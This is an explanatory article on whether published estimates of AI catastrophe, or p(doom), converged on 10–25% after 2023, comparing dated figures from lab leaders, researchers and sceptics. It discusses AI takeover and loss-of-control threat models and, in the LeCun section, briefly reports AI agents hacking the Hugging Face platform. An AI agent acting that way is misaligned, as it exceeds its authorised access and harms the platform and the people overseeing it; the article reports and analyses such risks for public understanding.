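# Did prominent estimates of AI catastrophe converge on 10–25% after 2023?

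## The claim of convergence and how it can be checked

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The figure is a personal judgement, since there are no past cases to count. Well-known people in AI have publicly stated such figures since 2023, and many of the most familiar ones lie between 10% and 25% inclusive ("the band").

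*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) puts the estimates of three industry leaders at about 10–25%: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off a public alarm, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) argues that no data support such numbers, but people still cite them.

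Growiec and Prettner do not claim that experts have come to agree, although a reader who keeps seeing the same few numbers may well conclude so. They also report expert figures that range from 0% (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who have both long warned of extinction). Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, likewise describes prominent researchers as holding dramatically different views. Growiec and Prettner's table of named estimates has rows for Amodei and Musk, but none for Altman.

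Estimates cluster when many of them lie close together at one time, and they converge when estimates by the same people move closer together over time. Two people who go from 1% and 99% to 30% and 70% have converged without forming a cluster, and a cluster can exist for years although nobody in it has changed their estimate. The figures in print in 2026 are at most evidence about clustering, not about convergence.

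### Where the term came from

According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the term "p(doom)" began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, an online community with a strong interest in probability and the risks of AI. The earliest use seems to be from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic, wondered in an online discussion why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently and suggested attention-seeking as one possible reason.

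The term reached a wider public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits noted in The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat* that by the summer, executives and safety researchers had spent months offering P(doom) predictions. He wrote that the worry peaked in May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research.

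By December the number had also become a sign of which camp a person belonged to. Business Insider India's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) explained that a high p(doom) means "you're a doomer", a person who thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly. This matters for convergence because people who know what a number signals have a reason to choose it with an audience in mind.

### How the definition decides who is in the band

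People who state a p(doom) have no standard method for estimating it and no standard definition of "doom". In *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a scholarly overview of AI dangers, the term generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* counts at least four questions behind the published numbers: whether AI will kill everyone, whether it will end or permanently subjugate humanity, whether people will lose control of it, and whether things will simply go very badly. Amodei's 25% refers to the last of these. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

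Estimates also depend on which causes a person counts. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that experts worry both about people using AI as a weapon and about people losing control of it. Someone who counts both should arrive at a higher number than someone who counts only one. The post *Taboo P(doom)* objects that the term "P(doom)" lumps the death of everyone together with a future in which everyone lives very well but humanity captures only a small fraction of the value it might have had.

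Paul Christiano's estimates show how much a probability depends on the wording of the event. Christiano, a safety researcher who had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published separate probabilities for different events in April 2023. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI able to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate, April 2023 | In the band? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% | Yes |
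| Any AI takeover, including one by later systems that AI builds | 22% | Yes |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% | Yes |
| Most humans die, from any cause, within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | Yes |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | No |

The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover (such as through war or terrorism) and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. The 20% is for the death of "most humans", by which Christiano meant more than half, so it is not strictly a figure for extinction.

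People compiling lists of estimates could therefore choose between two figures from Christiano. In a podcast interview that same month, he gave a 10 to 20% chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead, and also something closer to 50-50 for "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The headline of Bove (2023), *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, uses the lower figure. The blogger Scott Alexander had listed Christiano at 10–20% a month earlier, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), whereas Growiec and Prettner list him at about 50%. To anyone comparing the 2023 list with the 2026 paper, Christiano would appear to have more than doubled his estimate and left the 10–25% band, although he had given both figures by the end of April 2023.

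Hinton's estimate also differs between sources published in the same year, from about 50% in Growiec and Prettner to 10–20% in Axios. He has given both kinds of answer, the higher as his own impression and the lower after allowing for what other people think.

Christiano's earlier statements do not settle what his initial estimate was. In December 2021 he spoke on the podcast AXRP (2021) of a 10% or 20% hit to human potential "in expectation", with the chance of success already included. This is an expected loss rather than a probability of catastrophe, so it does not show that his estimate was already in the 10–25% band. A 20% chance of losing everything and a 40% chance of losing half both produce an expected loss of 20%.

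The conditions attached to an estimate can change it as much as definitions can. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by human-built systems allowed for people's efforts to prevent one. Without any such effort, he said, his estimate would be more like 50%. A reader who replied to the post *Stop talking about p(doom)* argued that the term leaves out what people do about the risk, so the number sounds like a constant of nature. When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he wrote that he expects a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) without more robust alignment. Because that statement is conditional and gives no percentage, it cannot be used to update any row of the table.

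Even two people who agree on the event, the conditions and the number may disagree about nearly everything else. Growiec and Prettner split p(doom) into four steps: the probability p₁ that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives within a set period, the probability p₂ that it then takes over the important decisions, the probability p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and the probability p₄ that an AI whose goals start out well cannot correct them when they later go wrong. There are two routes to catastrophe, and their probabilities add up:

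p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Someone with no idea about any of the steps might put 50% on each and get 19%. Someone who is certain that such AI will arrive, but puts takeover at 30%, bad goals at 30% and failure to correct them at 50%, gets 20%. Someone equally certain of its arrival who puts takeover at 80% and each remaining step at 10% gets 15%. The economists chose these inputs as illustrations, and they know of no one who has asked the experts for theirs. Still, the examples show that a cluster of totals between 15% and 20% could include people with detailed and incompatible views as well as people who just put 50% on every step.

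### Four ways to fill the band

If more estimates fall in the 10–25% band in 2026 than in 2023, one possible reason is that the same people moved closer together, which is convergence proper. Showing this requires a fixed group of people, with at least two dated statements from each about the same event, over the same time horizon and under the same conditions. The group must include people who started far outside the band. The comparison must also allow for ordinary variation in each person's answers. Christiano wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence, so a ten-point shift between two interviews is weak evidence that someone's view has changed. This variation also creates a bias, because people whose first answer was unusually extreme will tend to give a more ordinary second answer even if their views have not changed.

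Newcomers may also have given estimates in the middle while everyone else kept theirs. Alexander's list of March 2023 names six people: Scott Aaronson at 2%, William MacAskill at 3%, Christiano at 10–20%, Eli Lifland at 35%, Holden Karnofsky at 50% on a related question, and Yudkowsky above 90%. Only Christiano falls in the 10–25% band. In September 2026, Axios reported figures for four people (Hinton, Musk, Amodei and Hubinger), none of whom is on Alexander's list. The comparison is rough, because Alexander meant to illustrate how much opinion varied among people already concerned about AI, not to take a census. But it fits the arrival of newcomers at least as well as it fits people changing their minds. Distinguishing these explanations would require the date of each person's first figure and any earlier remarks that reveal what the person thought before giving a number.

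Alternatively, journalists may have begun to quote people with mid-range estimates more often, even though nobody changed their estimate and nobody new gave one. Testing this requires listing people by a rule that ignores their estimates, then counting how often the press repeats each person's estimate. Existing collections often don't meet this standard. The forum user bardoonii, who built a search tool for podcasts on AI safety, acknowledged a "real gap" in its coverage of people with estimates below 5% and asked other users for suitable episodes.

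Whose estimates are counted can easily matter more than how wide the band is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% from a self-selected audience at Harvard before the event began. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to nearly the same question. The mean in that survey was 16.2%, which is inside the band, because a minority of high answers pulled it far above the median.

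Finally, some ranges are so wide that they include 10–25% whether or not the speaker favours it. Sean Thomas's table in *The Spectator* in March 2024 lists Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI, at 5–50% and Jan Leike, then head of alignment there, at 10–90%. Growiec and Prettner also quote 5–50% from Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Hubinger's "over 10%" raises a similar difficulty, since 11% and 95% would both satisfy it. Interpreting these figures would require the speaker's best single guess and an explanation of the range, which might express uncertainty about one event or different answers for different events. Two of the public compilations were made with some care. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* shows ranges as ranges, and Globaia removed figures that it could not trace to a person's own words.

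### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether estimates have drawn closer together also depends on the scale. The obvious choice is percentage points, and the alternative is log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. In base 10, one unit of log-odds is a tenfold change in the odds.

| Probability | Odds of catastrophe | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.00 |
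| 10% | 1 to 9 | −0.95 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −0.60 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +2.00 |

In percentage points, 0.01% is close to the band. It is about ten points below 10%, the same distance as from 10% to 20%, while 99% is 79 points above 20%. In log-odds, the distance from 10% to 20% is only 0.35 units, compared with 3.05 from 0.01% to 10% and 2.60 from 20% to 99%. On this scale, LeCun, whom Growiec and Prettner's table lists below 0.01%, is further from the people in the middle than someone at 99% is.

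The main reason to use log-odds is that they show the effect of evidence directly. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds of catastrophe by how many times more probable that evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Multiplying odds means adding on a logarithmic scale, so people who read the evidence in the same way all move by the same distance. Evidence that is three times as probable if catastrophe is coming moves one person from 10% to 25%, across the entire band, and another from 20% to 43%. But it moves a third person only from 0.01% to 0.03%, and a fourth only from 99% to 99.7%. If their estimates were reported as percentages, only the two in the middle would appear to have changed their minds, although all four moved by 0.48 units on the log-odds scale.

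Evidence can also make estimates appear to converge when they haven't. Reassuring evidence of the same strength lowers one person's estimate from 10% to 3.6% and the other's from 20% to 7.7%. The gap between them shrinks from ten percentage points to about four, but in log-odds they are exactly as far apart as before.

Log-odds also have drawbacks. They have no finite value at 0% or 100%, and they make the difference between one in a million and one in a billion slightly larger than the difference between 10% and 99%. The choice of scale also affects whose estimates fall in the 10–25% band. The midpoint of Legg's 5–50% range is 27.5% in percentage points, just outside the band, but about 19% in log-odds, well inside it. A claim of convergence is therefore much safer if it holds on both scales.

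### Three candidate explanations

If some clustering remains after these checks, the three main candidate explanations are anchoring, social conformity and shared evidence. They can operate together, and they may affect people choosing a first number as well as people revising an old one. Anchoring pulls a person's estimate towards a number they have already heard, so someone who has often come across "10 to 20%" ends up near it. Social conformity shifts what people say towards what others say or will accept, whether or not their private beliefs also shift. Shared evidence consists of facts and arguments that reach everyone and move their estimates for the same reason.

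## Figures from lab leaders, academics who changed their minds and moderate safety researchers

The table below lists fifteen people whom commentators usually place in or near the 10–25% band, which makes them the first to check for a shift towards it after 2023. They are leaders of AI companies, two academics who became alarmed in 2023, and safety researchers and writers who are not very confident of either safety or disaster.

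Each person falls into one of four categories. "Moved into the band" means they gave an earlier figure outside 10–25% and a later one inside it. "There before 2023" means they gave a figure inside the band before 2023. "Stayed put" means they gave their first clear figure in 2023 or later and have given no later figure that clearly differs from it. "Too wide to place" covers people who have given a broad range, an open-ended figure such as "above 10%", or no number.

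| Person | Figures, with dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% (2023); 25% (September 2025) | Stayed put |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Several figures from 10% to 30% | Stayed put |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | No number; risk "pretty high" (June 2025) | Too wide to place |
| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic | 0–10% (July 2025) | Too wide to place |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 5–50% (2011) | Too wide to place |
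| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Above 0% (October 2025) | Too wide to place |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Above 0% (February 2024) | Too wide to place |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% at first; 10–20% (2024 and 2025); about 10% (September 2026) | Stayed put |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% (July 2023) | Stayed put |
| Toby Ord | 10% (2020 and October 2023) | There before 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | 22% for an AI takeover, 46% for any irreversible failure (April 2023) | Stayed put |
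| Jan Leike | 10–90% (July 2023) | Too wide to place |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% (August 2022) | Too wide to place |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% for extinction within a decade (September 2026) | Too wide to place |
| Scott Alexander | About 33% (March 2023); 20% (2026) | Moved into the band |

### Lab leaders

Amodei has the clearest record of the company leaders. In 2023 he gave a range of 10–25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that when an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on stage, he said he hated the term but saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That is the top of his earlier range, so he may have become slightly more worried or may just have given a shorter answer. Axios noted that he was already on record with 25%, which supports the second explanation.

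Amodei's wording is also too loose to reveal a small change. In the same answer, he put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%. That and his 25% for things going very badly add up to 100%, which excludes a mediocre future or a disaster from which people recover. He probably didn't mean that literally and seems to have been dividing the future roughly into good and bad. He also answered a broader question than the one Axios had in mind, which was whether AI destroys humanity. If extinction counts as things going very badly, his probability of extinction can't be higher than 25%, but it could be much lower.

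Musk has given several figures between 10% and 30%, so he has been in the band or a little above it. Journalists mostly repeat 20% as his upper figure, as Axios did in 2025 and again in September 2026. In July 2025, after xAI released Grok 4, he said without giving a number that AI would most likely turn out well and that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not. The distance from 10% to 30% is 0.59 units of log-odds, almost exactly the distance between the 33% and 66% that Christiano said he might give on different days, so the spread in Musk's figures is not good evidence that he changed his mind.

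An online summary of podcast interviews wrongly credits Pichai with an estimate of about 10%. Lex Fridman, who interviewed him in June 2025, was the one who said, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%." Pichai said he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios, although "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". "Pretty high" could mean 5% to one listener and 50% to another, so his answer doesn't place him in the 10–25% band.

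Legg's range of 5–50% is too old to show that his view changed after 2023. He gave it in 2011, in a written interview on the rationalist forum LessWrong, twelve years before p(doom) became a public talking point. Growiec and Prettner still quoted it in 2026, but its appearance in newer lists doesn't make it a new estimate.

Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave 0–10% on a podcast in July 2025. Only the top of his range reaches the 10–25% band, so it would be reasonable to place him below it. But a range that starts at zero covers both dismissing the risk and giving it a one in ten chance.

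Altman and Hassabis have committed to even less. Altman called the risk "big enough to take seriously" in October 2025. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in February 2024 that it was above zero and "worth researching really carefully". That doesn't support the roughly 10–25% that Growiec and Prettner attribute to Hassabis, since even Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% could be above zero.

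Altman has since sounded more worried. In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that he and other OpenAI leaders had just described AI as speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. Without a number from before or after, we can't tell whether his estimate rose or he became more willing to talk about the risk.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio are more likely to have changed their estimates, because both became publicly alarmed in 2023. Harford (2026) recalls in *The problem with P(doom)* that Hinton resigned from Google that year, citing his age but also warning that the technology was increasingly dangerous. The campaign group PauseAI notes in its *List of p(doom) values* that Hinton at first mentioned 10% and later said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity. The second remark is not a 50% estimate of extinction,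 because the outcomes that aren't good include many in which humanity survives.

His later statements cover different events and time spans. The last column of the table below shows each figure as a yearly risk, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year.

| Date | Figure | Event and time span | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Above 50% on his own impression; 10–20% after weighing other views | Existential catastrophe | – |
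| Late 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction within 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI eventually takes control from humans | – |
| July 2025 | 20% | Catastrophic harm within 20 years | 1.11% |
| September 2026 | About 10% | AI kills all humans, apparently within a decade | 1.05% |

Both figures from June 2024 come from one question session with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, so they don't show any movement over time. The higher one is an independent impression, based on the arguments alone. Only the lower one falls in the band, and it is an all-things-considered estimate, based on both the arguments and other people's opinions.

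Hinton's all-things-considered range changed very little after that, but the events he applied it to did change. Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat* reports a late-2024 interview with BBC Radio 4 in which he applied it to the end of humanity. A few months later, TechSpot reported the same 10–20% for AI eventually taking control away from humans. Loss of control need not mean extinction, so someone distinguishing the two would normally give loss of control a higher probability. Hinton used one range for both, which suggests that he meant it as a rough indication of serious risk. He more or less confirmed this in October 2026, when he said that he was not predicting anything specific, according to The Next Web's *Geoffrey Hinton tells the Guardian humans are creating ‘alien beings’* (2026).

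Hinton's later percentage was half his earlier one, but it may also cover half the time. *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025), a summary of a public interview, reports that he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. In September 2026, he told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10% was "not unreasonable", and added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate. He was responding to Hubinger's claim of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. If Hinton's 10% covers the same decade, it implies almost the same yearly risk as his earlier estimate, for an event that is at least as bad.

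A Chinese account of the *Newsnight* interview, 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), also supports this reading. It reports that Hinton called an estimate of only 1% silly and said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20 years, and now perhaps ten years or less. A 10% chance within ten years means three times the yearly risk of a 10% chance over 30 years. If that risk continued for 30 years, the total would be 27%, slightly above the band. Hinton has not done this calculation in public, and the assumption of a constant yearly risk may well be wrong. Still, his percentage could stay in the band while his concern grew considerably.

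The press has been slow to report the change. A month after *Newsnight*, The Next Web still gave his figure as 10–20% for the "coming decades".

Bengio's record is much shorter. In July 2023 he told ABC News in Australia that he put the probability "that it turns out catastrophic" at around 20%, a figure he built up from estimates of several steps. In October 2026 he and Hinton joined hundreds of other scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking, and to record failures of containment. The appeal showed continuing concern but included no new probability. Bengio's public estimate therefore remains 20% partly because he has not given another, and he may now have a different figure in mind.

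Neither man has a known estimate from before 2023, so their starting points are uncertain. Hinton's old timescale of 30 to 50 years is only a partial clue, because a person can think a danger is distant and still consider it likely in the end. A later date does imply a lower probability within any fixed period, such as the next 20 years, and it is quite plausible that both men would have answered below 10% in, say, 2020. They would then have moved up into the 10–25% band before they named a number, so a comparison of their published estimates can't show the change.

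### Safety researchers and writers

At least one estimate was in the 10–25% range before the wider public had heard of p(doom). In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human values at one in ten over the next hundred years. His estimate was still 10% in October 2023. GPT-4 and the public alarm of spring 2023 therefore cannot explain how he arrived at that figure.

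Hubinger's September 2026 estimate describes a much greater danger than Ord's 10%, although the two figures look similar. Hubinger wrote that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted by Harford. Spread evenly, that is a minimum of about 1% a year, ten times the roughly 0.1% a year implied by Ord's 10% over a century. Hubinger's figure also covers only extinction, whereas Ord's includes catastrophes that people survive.

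Hubinger has no known earlier figure. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, gives his minimum, which a reader could easily mistake for his best guess. 凤凰网科技 misattributed the figure to Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation Hubinger was responding to.

His statement also shows a disagreement within Anthropic. Mann's 0–10% and Hubinger's "above 10%" do not overlap, although both men work on advanced AI there and presumably see much of the same evidence. They spoke fourteen months apart, and AI advanced quickly in that time, which may explain part of the gap. But Hubinger was describing only extinction within ten years. Including other catastrophes or a longer period could not have lowered his figure, and any increase would have widened the gap.

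Christiano counts as unchanged because all his figures date from April 2023. He commented again in September 2026, when he joined OpenAI's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". This wording suggests that he thinks the danger is closer than he used to. It doesn't include a probability, and "meaningful risk" could describe a 3% chance within two years or a 30% chance.

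Leike and Karnofsky both gave ranges of 10–90%, but only Leike's, from July 2023, was an estimate of his own. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was describing in August 2022 which opinions he considered defensible if transformative AI arrives very soon, a premise many people would reject. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, by which he meant anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. Both ranges have a midpoint of 50% on either scale, well above the 10–25% band, which covers only the lowest part of each range.

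Alexander is the only person here with an earlier figure outside the band and a later one inside it. In March 2023, in the same post that listed other people's estimates, he put his own at about 33%, though he admitted that he went back and forth. His 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *My AI Opinions*, defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given companies' current safety efforts, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross that point will want to eliminate humans. He would say 50% if companies did only what ordinary commercial incentives encouraged.

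Both of Alexander's headline figures are about AI killing people, so a change of definition probably does not explain much of the fall from 33% to 20%, but ordinary variation might. The fall is 13 percentage points, or 0.29 units of log-odds, about half the distance between Christiano's estimates on good and bad days. However, 20% was a standing estimate. Alexander writes that he was already using it before he considered an international pause in AI development realistic. He now thinks a well-designed pause has about a 40% chance of happening in time, which by simple arithmetic would cut his 20% to 12%. He kept 20%, partly because he expects a pause mostly to delay the danger, but either figure is within the 10–25% band.

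Alexander's and Christiano's estimates both fall within the 10–25% band only for the narrower kind of catastrophe. Even if the first such AIs do not eliminate humanity, Alexander sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war on the way to superintelligence. Adding 30% of the remaining 80% to his original 20% gives 44%. Christiano's corresponding figure in April 2023 was 46%, and his 22% for a takeover is close to Alexander's 20%. These comparisons are only approximate because the two men define their events differently.

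Other people's lists do not yet reflect Alexander's lower figure. PauseAI's list, which runs from highest to lowest, places him just below Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose estimate Alexander gave as 35% in 2023.

### How many people moved

Of these fifteen people, only Alexander moved into the 10–25% band after 2023, and he came from a higher figure. One was already there before 2023, five did not move, and eight gave no figure precise enough to place. The count of one assumes that the 13-point difference between Alexander's two figures is a real change. If it is within his normal variation, the count is zero. Including Hinton and Bengio, on the assumption that both would have answered below 10% before 2023, would make the count three, but only Alexander's move is between two published figures.

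These numbers are weak evidence about the wider debate, for two reasons. Most of the people whose estimates stayed the same have no figure from before 2023, so they could have changed their minds earlier without any record of it. The group also consists mainly of people known for moderate views, so it is not surprising that many of them fall in the 10–25% band. It excludes people who held extreme views and kept them, as well as people who started with moderate views and moved away from them.

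Most people in this group did not publicly revise their estimates into the 10–25% range. The first known figures from Amodei, Bengio and Hinton were already within it. In 2026, the group's statements changed in other ways. Hinton shortened his time span, Christiano began to speak of the very near term, and Altman's language became more alarmed. Only Hinton gave a number, which was the same as his first.

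## Figures outside the band and people who crossed its edges

The other half of the claim is that people near 0% and near 99% kept their estimates while others converged on 10–25%. The table below covers five well-known people at the two extremes.

| Person | Figure | Latest statement |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% to 99.999999% (2024) | Nobody could control superintelligence (September 2026) |
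| Eliezer Yudkowsky, writer on AI risk | Above 95% (undated) | AI is advancing much faster than work on aligning it (October 2025) |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Below 0.01% (April 2024) | Not worried "at all" about extinction (October 2026) |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | 0% (2024) | Many common fears about technology rest on a misunderstanding (June 2026) |
| Grady Booch, software engineer | About 0% (December 2023) | No later statement known |

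All five seem to hold the same views as before, but this is hard to judge from their numbers because most of the recent statements contain none and the most extreme figures were never meant to be precise.

### Near certainty

Measured in log-odds, Yampolskiy's estimate has moved further than anyone's. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gave it as 99.999999% in April 2024, and two months later it was 99.9%. That is a fall from 8 to 3 in log-odds, a larger change than from 0.01% to 10%. But he had not become more hopeful. In an interview recorded in September 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he explained that his 99% "just represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence". He compared it to the odds of building a perpetual motion machine, which anyone would put at zero without worrying about decimals. He thinks that controlling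 a superintelligence would mean never making a mistake, however much the AI improved itself and whoever tried to hack it, and that no complex software can meet that standard.

Yampolskiy has also given a half-serious reason for the growing number of nines in his estimate. When Info-Tech asked about his 99.99%, he replied that he keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and that each of them logically adds another nine. A separate reason does add a full nine if it leaves a 10% chance of survival. If his own reasons leave a 1% chance, the chance of surviving both is 0.1%, so his estimate rises from 99% to 99.9%. A separate danger of 20% would raise it only to 99.2%, whereas averaging his estimate with that of a person at 20% would lower it.

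His figure is also conditional on people building superintelligence, which he wants governments to ban permanently. Someone who agreed with him about control but saw an 80% chance of a lasting ban would have an overall p(doom) of about 20%, in the middle of the band. Yampolskiy is far from that position, since he expects AI to begin improving itself around 2027.

Yudkowsky's record shows no clear change either. Scott Alexander wrote in March 2023 that Yudkowsky seemed to be above 90%, and later lists have him above 95%, which is compatible with an unchanged belief. In an October 2025 interview, summarized in Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), he argued that companies are making AI more capable much faster than anyone is learning to align it, and that the first catastrophic failure would be irreversible.

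In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) traces this view to an older three-step argument, which he disputes: AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent, and turns out to have lethally wrong goals. One difficulty is that three steps reach a combined 95% only if they average more than 98% each. At 90% each, the total is 73%. In Yudkowsky's favour, the last step doesn't depend on a single scenario. An AI with the wrong goals might kill people as a side effect, to use their resources or to protect itself, so ruling out one of these would not make people safe.

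Yudkowsky objects to single p(doom) figures. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call such figures defeatist because the danger depends on how society responds. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. Readers who mistake the second view for the first may give up on preventing an avoidable disaster. Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

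According to the same page, Geoffrey Hinton was wrong to attribute an estimate of 99.999% to Yudkowsky, and that figure would be an "insane degree of confidence". Yampolskiy's highest figure is much closer to 100%. The people near 99% therefore disagree about how certain anyone can be, although their estimates would nearly overlap on a chart in percentage points.

### Near zero

LeCun put the chance of AI catastrophe below 0.01%, which TechRadar described as less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. In September 2026 Axios quoted him as saying that p(doom) is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and reported his view that any figure is a wild guess. This comparison sets a much looser limit, because someone who put the chance of a nuclear holocaust at 5% could say the same thing with a p(doom) of 0.5%, 50 times LeCun's old maximum. His estimate may therefore have changed, but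 nothing he has said suggests that he is more worried.

In May, he was just as dismissive in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), calling extinction fears "extremely destructive". In October, Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reported that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the headline actually referred to recent incidents of AI agents acting on their own, including a July hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. LeCun blamed badly designed test environments.

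His basic reason has been the same since at least 2023, when TechSpot quoted him as calling the fear of an AI takeover "a projection of human nature on machines". He added that if people realise an AI is unsafe, "you just don't build it". Yampolskiy also thinks that not building superintelligence would be easy in principle, but he doubts that companies will hold back, because each expects its rivals to continue if it stops. Part of the enormous gap between their estimates therefore comes from disagreement about whether people will choose not to build dangerous AI.

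Andreessen bases his 0% on the claim that AI is mathematics and code, isn't alive, and so doesn't want anything. Aktagon's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2026), a summary of his 2023 essay of the same name, presents the fear that AI will kill everyone as a category error for this reason. This is a weak answer to Yudkowsky, whose argument requires only a system that pursues a goal effectively, whether or not it is alive. Andreessen has not softened since, though the two later views cited here are not probabilities of extinction. In May, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026), he expected AI's long-term impact to be overwhelmingly positive. A month later, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), he attributed many common fears about technology to a misunderstanding of how innovation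 creates opportunity.

Booch equated his p(doom) with the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him, and offered no argument for it. For an ordinary room, that probability has roughly 10²⁶ zeros after the decimal point, so if he meant it literally, no realistic evidence could bring him near the band. He probably meant it as a rejection of the risk rather than a numerical estimate.

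### From 50% to 90%

A large group of people think catastrophe is at least as likely as not, but not certain, which places them between the moderate middle and the high extreme.

| Person | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | About 20% (about 2021) | Above 80% (2023) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 70% (2023) | 70–80% (April 2025) |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | – | 70% (September 2025) |
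| David Duvenaud, University of Toronto | – | 85% (April 2025) |
| David Krueger, machine learning professor | – | 75% (undated) |
| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | – | Above 90% (April 2025) |
| Geoffrey Irving, AI safety researcher | – | 50% if people build superintelligence (October 2026) |

Hendrycks is the clearest case of someone leaving the band. If Anyone Builds It quotes his 2023 statement that his p(doom) was above 80% and had been about 20% two years earlier. A move from 20% to 80% is 1.2 units of log-odds, about four times the size of Alexander's move in the opposite direction. Justifying it would take evidence 16 times as likely in a world where catastrophe is coming as in one where it is not. He gave the earlier figure from memory, so it may be quite inaccurate, but even a rise from 30% would be large. Most or all of the change happened before the end of 2023, and no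 later figure from him is known.

Mowshowitz had raised his estimate to 70% by September 2025, moving further from the band. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, barely changed his. In 2023 he put the probability of doom at 70% and called people below about 20% "very unreasonable", which would include people in most of the band. His later range starts at 70%.

Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, so he has had access to much the same evidence as many people whose estimates fall in the band. His 50% is already lower than the others' figures, and it assumes that people build superintelligence, so his overall estimate may be lower still.

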